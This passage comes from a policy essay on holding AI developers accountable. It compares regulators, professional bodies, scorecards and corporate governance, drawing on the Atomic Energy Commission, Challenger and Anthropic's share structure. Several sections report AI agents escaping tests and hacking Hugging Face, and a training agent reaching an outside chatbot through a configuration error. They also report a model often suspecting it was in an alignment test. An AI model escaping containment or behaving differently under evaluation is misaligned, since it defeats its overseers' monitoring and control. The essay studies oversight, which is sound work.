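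The Court did not decide how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officials. In October a New York trial judge considered the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Department of Justice had dismissed by email on the president's constitutional authority (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). He ruled for the civil service protections and warned that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts agree, the career staff who carry out inspections will be better protected from dismissal than the people who lead them.

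An AI regulator with the power to stop a training run would probably have leaders whom the president can dismiss, while a body whose head he cannot dismiss, such as the GAO, can only report. The president's power of dismissal matters more for a state project than for a private lab. He may want to protect a favoured company from its regulator, but in a state project he would be choosing who inspects his own programme.

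Congress could still make such dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. If the law also barred the project from starting a large training run without the commission's approval, a president who dismissed the members opposed to a run might leave too few to approve it.

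### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried letting one agency develop a dangerous technology and supervise its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants in 1947. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for encouraging the industry and licensing its reactors. The same five commissioners also oversaw nuclear weapons production.

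They recognised the conflict and in 1961 separated the licensing staff from the staff who developed reactors. But both groups still answered to the commissioners, who could decide what to do with bad news. A 1957 study for the commission had estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When a review in the mid-1960s indicated that accidents at larger reactors could be much worse, the commission did not publish it, and the papers became public only in 1973. By then, public hearings had also revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

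The Atomic Energy Commission had better access to the nuclear programme than any outside inspector could get, but almost no independence from it. Congress had a specialist joint committee on atomic energy, with its own staff and unusual legal powers, but the committee largely shared the commission's enthusiasm. Deeks's proposed joint committee on AI could develop the same loyalty to a state project. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency took over the research and weapons work, which later passed to the Department of Energy.

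This reform gave civilian reactors an outside regulator but left the weapons plants largely to supervise themselves. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst) describes the Department of Energy's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problems. Wartime haste and the ignorance of the 1940s explain part of the damage, so it cannot all be blamed on self-supervision. Still, outsiders found the plants hard to discipline. When Ohio sought fines over pollution from a uranium plant, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federal government was immune from fines for past violations of the laws at issue. Congress removed that immunity for hazardous waste violations later that year.

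A secret AGI project would be more like the nuclear weapons plants than the civilian reactors, because it would have no private licensee for a regulator to inspect. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but the secretary of energy decides whether to accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more independent, but its independence has become less secure. President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause, and *Slaughter* makes such a dismissal much harder to challenge.

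### What regulators can demand of a private lab

The European Commission has the clearest legal power of any regulator over American labs. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

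The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to a Reuters summary, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

The Commission's main legal difficulty may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. The timing of the Hugging Face attack complicates that argument, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol widely when the attack began. If the release included Europe, the model was on the market by then, although the test had started earlier. The exemption may apply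 differently to the other model that took part. If it does cover the escapes, the Commission could inspect a finished product in detail but would have little say over the stage at which these agents escaped.

The United States has no equivalent power. According to The Cairo Review, the executive order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary 30-day procedure, explicitly rejects a licensing system. The tests are classified, and the government promises companies confidentiality. This makes it easier for companies to share sensitive information, but the public and most of Congress may never learn what the testers found. The Commerce Department also published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took it down.

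| Body | Access | Independence | Who can act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Separate from the companies, but also promotes Europe's AI industry | The Commission itself, subject to the EU's courts |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with each company | Part of the Commerce Department | The company, or officials who have other legal powers |
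| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each company | Part of a government department | The company, or British ministers |

The two institutes are technically capable, and their agreements give them more access to unreleased models than most outsiders have. But a company that disliked their findings could stop co-operating, unless it feared the officials behind them. The government's restriction of Fable 5 gave American companies some reason for that fear.

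Good access may also be less informative than it looks. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK institute reported on a test of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model might behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and an inspector general in a state project would face the same problem.

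### Whether public bodies obey regulators

Pollution and drinking water regulation provide the nearest large body of evidence on whether a regulator would treat a company and a government project alike under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under two American laws.

Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They estimated the effect of public ownership after adjusting for differences between facilities, such as size or water source, and for local income and poverty, past violations, the state and the year. Their analysis of punishment included only facilities that had broken the rules.

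| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | About 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations at water utilities | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment under the Clean Air Act | About 1% less likely | No |
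| A fine under the Clean Air Act | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | About 3% less likely | No |

The percentages for violations are relative, and the absolute differences are small. Public ownership raised the chance of a high-priority air violation in a given year by about one percentage point. The result for monitoring and reporting is the most relevant to AI. A water utility may exceed a health limit because its river is dirty, but taking samples on time and reporting the results depend mainly on its managers.

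Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to the different costs that public and private managers face. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A fine on a public agency falls on the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only water supply. Public agencies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, then won an exemption from Congress.

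These reasons would apply especially strongly to a state AGI project because it would be the only one of its kind, the president would probably support it, and its defenders could say that a delay helped a foreign rival. The statistics are weaker evidence. About 87% of the public power plants belonged to local governments, and only 15 were federal. The researchers could not assign ownership at random, so public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the data do not capture. When the air pollution sample included more than power plants and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Water utilities also follow detailed standards that inspectors know how to check, but no comparable standards exist yet for keeping AI agents inside a test.

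The explanation also depends on conditions that do not always hold for private labs. A company can pass on the cost of a safety rule if its competitors must follow the rule too, but under a voluntary scheme a careful company may fall behind. Konisky and Teodoro's theory also assumes that the regulator knows about violations, whereas OpenAI's staff knew about the escaped agents weeks before any official did. The study therefore gives some reason to expect a private lab to obey a binding, well-policed rule more often than a state project would, but no reason to expect good behaviour from a lab that is free to ignore the rule.

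The advantage of private ownership may also shrink as the government comes to rely on a lab. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A regulator might similarly hesitate to suspend a private company whose models run in classified military systems.

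## Professional accountability: engineers, researchers and their peers

Few inspectors understand an AI test as well as the people who built it, so professional accountability relies on other experts. It requires a standard that practitioners share, a body that applies the standard to particular cases, and a sanction.

American medicine has all of these. Each state has a medical board that licenses doctors, investigates complaints and can withdraw a licence. A doctor who loses her licence cannot lawfully practise in that state, even if a hospital wants to keep her. Doctors hold most of the seats on these boards, and critics often accuse the boards of leniency. But an employer cannot overrule the board, so a doctor who refuses to do something unsafe can cite a standard that her employer did not write.

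AI research has only fragments of a professional accountability system. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics that asks members to analyse the risks of the systems they build. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but nobody has to be a member to train a model. Academic conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but this matters little to a company that does not publish the work. No state requires a licence to build a frontier model. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

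A legislature could create a licensing board quickly, but giving the board a standard to apply would be harder. A medical board can judge a surgeon against accepted practice, but hardly any accepted practice exists for keeping a thousand AI agents inside a test. OpenAI itself argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the break-in at Hugging Face showed the need for stronger safety standards across the industry.

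### The Challenger accident

Romzek and Dubnick use "professional accountability" more loosely, to mean that an organisation defers to its experts, with or without a licensing board. They argue that NASA worked this way in the 1960s and that its later abandonment of the practice contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, would not seal properly in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing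 all seven people on board. NASA's most senior launch officials had not heard of the engineers' advice.

Romzek and Dubnick attribute this decision to changes at NASA after the Moon landings. The agency had to fight for its budget, and it won support for the shuttle partly by promising frequent and cheap flights, so it became more sensitive to politicians' demands. It also handed more work to contractors and relied more on a layered chain of command, in which managers at one level decided what the next level heard. The politicians' demands were legitimate, since Congress was entitled to expect results for its money. But Romzek and Dubnick warned in 1987 that the reforms under way after the accident continued the trend away from engineers' judgement and were as likely to worsen the problem as to solve it.

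The engineers' own accounts support part of this. Roger Boisjoly, who opposed the launch, wrote in an essay published by the Online Ethics Center that all the dissenters had stayed within their normal chain of command. He quotes a colleague who said of a boss who let the matter drop that "it's his prerogative". Boisjoly also wrote that the dissenters had suffered in varying degrees for testifying. He sued Thiokol and NASA, and in his account of the aftermath complained of "zero accountability to date". No professional body had the power to judge either his managers' decision or their treatment of him.

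### Vaughan's explanation

In *NASA Revisited*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2006) instead attributes the danger to what she calls the normalization of deviance. The O-rings had been eroding on earlier flights for years, and the engineers knew it. They had accepted a little damage, then more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how competent people could make this mistake. The shuttle was experimental, so something unexpected happened on every mission and one more anomaly did not stand out. A flight with less damage might follow one with more, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they looked normal. Each safe return confirmed the belief that the damage was tolerable. Nobody had to break a rule, and people who had followed every procedure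 felt sure they had done all they could for safety.

NASA had a demanding review before each launch, in which anyone could challenge the engineers' assessment of the risks. It failed because the reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, and those groups reported that the anomalies were safe to fly. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew that the O-rings eroded, so no one had to conceal anything, but the reviewers could not see how serious the erosion was.

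The two explanations overlap, because Vaughan also thinks budgets and schedules changed the engineers' culture. They differ over whether deferring to engineers would have protected the crew. It would have on the evening before the launch, when the engineers advised against launching. But in the years before, the same engineering community had repeatedly judged the O-rings safe enough, so a manager who deferred to it would have kept flying.

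The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 is a partial test of the two explanations. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat this as an acceptable risk. It did so even though, after Challenger, it had moved or retired the managers responsible, tracked anomalies more carefully and let engineers take part in the whole launch review. That favours Vaughan's explanation. But when engineers who saw film of the foam hitting Columbia's wing asked for satellite images of the damage, managers refused despite lacking adequate data, which looks much more like Romzek and Dubnick's account.

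### What each explanation predicts for AI developers

Romzek and Dubnick wrote about public agencies, so applying their argument to a company means replacing Congress with investors and customers. The predictions for a state project are inferences from NASA, which was far more open than a classified AGI project would be.

| | State project | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Romzek and Dubnick: outside pressure displaces expert judgement | Researchers object to a training run, and officials overrule them to meet a date promised to the president | Researchers object, and executives overrule them to meet a release date |
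| Vaughan: experts get used to warning signs | Staff treat small escapes as routine, and cleared reviewers see only the staff's summaries | Staff treat small escapes as routine, and the board sees only the staff's summaries |

An investigator could check a developer's files for overruled objections, which should be there if Romzek and Dubnick are right. If Vaughan is right, the files may contain no objections, only a series of reasonable-looking decisions to carry on.

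OpenAI's conduct in 2026 seems to fit both Romzek and Dubnick's account and Vaughan's. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing The New York Times, say that two employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. That exchange would fit Romzek and Dubnick almost exactly. The advice of 27 June fits Vaughan better, because the staff on call saw no reason to stop the test.

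The explanations also call for different remedies. Giving engineers the power to stop a test would help against impatient executives, but it would have made no difference on 27 June. That case called for outsiders who had not got used to the warning signs. Penalties may not help much either, because a fine does little to deter someone who does not believe she is taking a risk. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that deterrence assumes people weigh the punishment against the gain, while the decision to launch Challenger grew out of the culture and history in which people made it.

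Secrecy would make Vaughan's problem worse in a state project. Reviewers at NASA could at least ask colleagues in other parts of the agency, but classified programmes often restrict information even among people with clearance. The project would also have fewer newcomers who might find its habits strange.

### Safety frameworks as professional codes

Frontier developers' closest equivalent to a professional code is the safety framework, in which a company describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they therefore examine what each framework commits its company to do, using 65 criteria adapted from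 risk management in other dangerous industries.

The companies write the frameworks themselves, though outside standards and laws have some influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and covers the risks that Californian and European law require the company to address.

OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own standard. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. This arrangement may well work, but it doesn't include an outside judge.

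OpenAI added stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the weak points. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

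An incident on 20 September had shown how much depends on the person who gives that instruction. An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The work stopped only after two and a half hours. Staff seem to have spent most of that time deciding what to do, and a faster switch would not have shortened that decision. OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes one decision from staff who may have grown used to alerts, a kind of change that Vaughan's account would support.

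OpenAI also wants to support its decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated scoring of its attempts. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also mainly has to satisfy itself with its safety cases, whereas a British nuclear operator has to satisfy an outside regulator.

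The framework has affected OpenAI's decisions. After the September incident, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and EconoTimes reports that it held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra until they met its standards. These decisions delayed the company in a competitive market.

A company can retreat from a promise that only it enforces, as Anthropic's experience shows. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It retreated from that commitment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue.

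The argument is serious, and professions revise their codes too. But a medical board binds every doctor in the state, so a surgeon who refuses a reckless operation does not lose the patient to another licensed surgeon who is allowed to perform it. Anthropic's promise bound only Anthropic, so keeping it put the company at a disadvantage and, by the company's reasoning, may have been pointless. Anthropic could also decide when the promise no longer applied, even though it stood to benefit from dropping it. A code binding every developer would solve the first problem, and an independent body to apply it would solve the second.

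Competition also puts pressure on pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) predicted that market pressure would influence how long the labs' efforts last. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delay for a fixed period. Her proposal resembles a professional standard, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable.

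### Evaluators, dissenters and people who leave

Outside evaluators could supply some of the independent judgement the frameworks lack. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Unlike METR's six-day investigation of the break-in, the programme could let evaluators see ordinary decisions before anything goes wrong.

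The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

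If Vaughan is right, talking with staff matters more than having access to models. Test results seldom show the habits that let a warning pass as routine, but those habits come up when engineers explain to an outsider why they ignored an alert. Von Arx made a similar point when she said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who reads only documents chosen by the company is in much the same position as NASA's reviewers.

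Employees who talk to outsiders may also take a personal risk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had repeatedly violated its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Wang said the reason given to her was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

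Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the three researchers it dismissed are right. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break a legitimate rule. A profession would have a tribunal that could hear both sides in private and decide whether the researchers had acted properly. Without one, the two sides argued on social media, and the House Democrats sent Altman a list of questions. The researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking to outside experts. It could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

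Researchers have some collective influence. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, so a shared professional opinion is beginning to form. Their skills are scarce, and they can join a competitor or found one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Axios reported that by mid-August OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work. Such departures can embarrass a lab and deprive it of expertise. But researchers who leave can no longer see its records, and those who remain may be the least inclined to object.

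### Expert judgement under secrecy

A state project could keep some professional accountability by writing technical standards into its contracts and having scientists with clearance review one another's work. Whistleblower law would offer dissenters some protection. But sanctions would fall mostly on the experts rather than on the project, because the government decides who may have the clearance they need to do the job.

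In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The case against him included his past left-wing associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government did not annul the decision until 2022. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny clearance. A researcher on a state project who lost clearance after objecting to a test might therefore never get an independent ruling on why she lost it. She would also have trouble making her case in public the way OpenAI's former researchers did, and with only one project in the country, she could not take the same work elsewhere.

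The best-known example of scientists trying to be heard from inside a state project comes from the Manhattan Project. In June 1945, seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report on how the United States should use the atomic bomb. They called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States the trust of other countries and start an arms race, because the American lead could not last. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations.

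Franck took the report to Washington for Secretary of War Henry Stimson, but did not get to see him and left it with his office. In a covering note, Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, said that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. A panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration that month and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Stimson's advisers kept to their earlier recommendation to use the bomb without warning. There is no firm evidence that Stimson read the report.

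Expert peers considered the Franck group's central proposal and may have been right to reject it. The group might well have lost in a fair hearing too. But nobody had to question its members, answer their argument about an arms race or tell them why they had lost. Leo Szilard, another member, then collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to President Truman. The petition went through the army, which held it until it was too late for Truman to see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The scientists could not turn to voters or Congress without revealing the secret.

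A statute could require a state project to answer its employees' objections. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel not involved in the decision must review the opinion, a manager must answer in writing, and the employee can appeal. A similar rule would have obliged someone to answer Franck's group, at least on the technical questions. In a classified project, though, the panel members' clearances would depend on the same government, and the public might never learn which objections the panel had rejected.

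## Accountability to the public, customers and owners

People with no expertise in AI can also press a developer to explain itself. Reporters can publish what they find, which is a form of social accountability and can seldom compel a reply. Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, which is a form of market accountability and can cost a company money but may do little for safety. Writers often call both forms public pressure.

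One person can exert both social and market pressure on a lab. A ChatGPT subscriber adds to the social pressure on OpenAI by criticising it online, and adds a little market pressure if she also cancels her subscription. But many of the people a lab's mistakes could hurt have never paid it anything, so they often have to rely on the lab's concern for its reputation.

### Two public scorecards

Embarrassment holds companies to account better when outsiders can compare them by the same measure. Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, scored 10 companies, and the best results ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

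The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are only roughly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two disclosed nothing about the data used to build their models or the models' risks.

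The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at safety practices more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

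| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

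These grades depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. The panel could not have marked OpenAI down for earlier warning signs that the company had not disclosed.

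A company with a bad grade can also question the judges, since the panel includes the founder of Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and the institute has its own agenda. But the institute publishes its criteria and recommendations, so a company that disagrees can answer the criticism point by point.

### Whether low scores change conduct

The best evidence that scorecards work comes from the second edition of the transparency index, in May 2024. The average score had risen from 37 to 58 in about seven months. The researchers had asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 points each. Much of the gain in the average score had gone by the next edition, in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including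 OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports for that edition, while the researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. A scorecard may therefore discourage a well-known lab from being the most secretive in the industry, but not lead it to become open.

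Companies that sell to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The gap is widest on how they build their models, where they average about five times as many points. This seems to be the opposite of what Grant and Keohane would expect, which is that public pressure works best on companies with famous consumer brands. A likely reason is that a corporate buyer could face legal trouble over a model's training data, so its lawyers ask about the data before signing. However, only four companies sell purely to businesses, and IBM's score of 95 pulls up their average.

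The safety index offers weaker evidence. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a poor grade evidently does not lead every company to improve. The institute itself links the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. It also advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before wide internal use, and in November OpenAI adopted a review at that stage. However, the break-in, several investigations and a lawsuit from California all came between the advice and the new review, and any of them explains the change better than a C grade does.

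### A restored model and an abandoned promise

Customers can make a lab reverse a decision quickly when it takes away something they like. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The complaint was specific, OpenAI could meet it cheaply, and the users could cancel. But they were not asking for a safer product, and earlier that year OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

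Public criticism has had less effect on promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the retreat it had made in February. Anthropic seems not to have done so by October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that Anthropic would slow the most advanced development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic showed in November that it would still hold back a model on its own, when it delayed one for six weeks, but it made no general promise to do so again.

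Subscribers would not notice any loss from the abandoned promises, and a pause would have delayed the models they were paying for. Customers therefore cannot be relied on to hold the lab accountable for risks that fall mostly on other people. A large business customer that feared an accident would have more influence than an individual subscriber, and its contract could entitle it to information about the lab's safety tests.

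### Who can dismiss Anthropic's managers

Customers can stop using a company's products, but only its directors can dismiss the chief executive. At most listed companies the shareholders elect the directors, so managers answer indirectly to the owners. Anthropic has deliberately weakened this link. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors. Those investors have almost no say in who runs the company.

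Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains the arrangement. The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects the board from angry investors' lawsuits when it puts safety ahead of profit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The stock comes in five classes:

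| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own stakes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
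| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their votes would matter if most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' share then votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have been members of their company for 90 days. Many technology founders keep control in a similar way, though the trust is more unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

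The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October it had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a vacancy. Because it can replace most of the board, it is the forum with the most power over Anthropic's managers. But its power is less secure than a majority of seats suggests, for several reasons:

- One of the four board seats it fills was also vacant in October. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust's three directors could therefore not have outvoted Dario Amodei and the other two without winning over one of them.
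- When the trust picks a "designated" director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, as 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work, but exempts companies that a single holder controls.
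- Founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.

The trust also answers to almost no one outside it. Its trustees choose their own successors, and loops notes that its founding agreement is secret and that it doesn't have to make public filings. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

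There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a board that had to satisfy ordinary investors might never delay a profitable model, while the trustees gain nothing from releasing one early. But if the trustees fail to act on a warning, no outside body has a clear right to ask them why.

### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI's board had full legal power over its chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern. Even so, directors may be unable to use their legal powers when doing so would drive away staff and investors the company needs.

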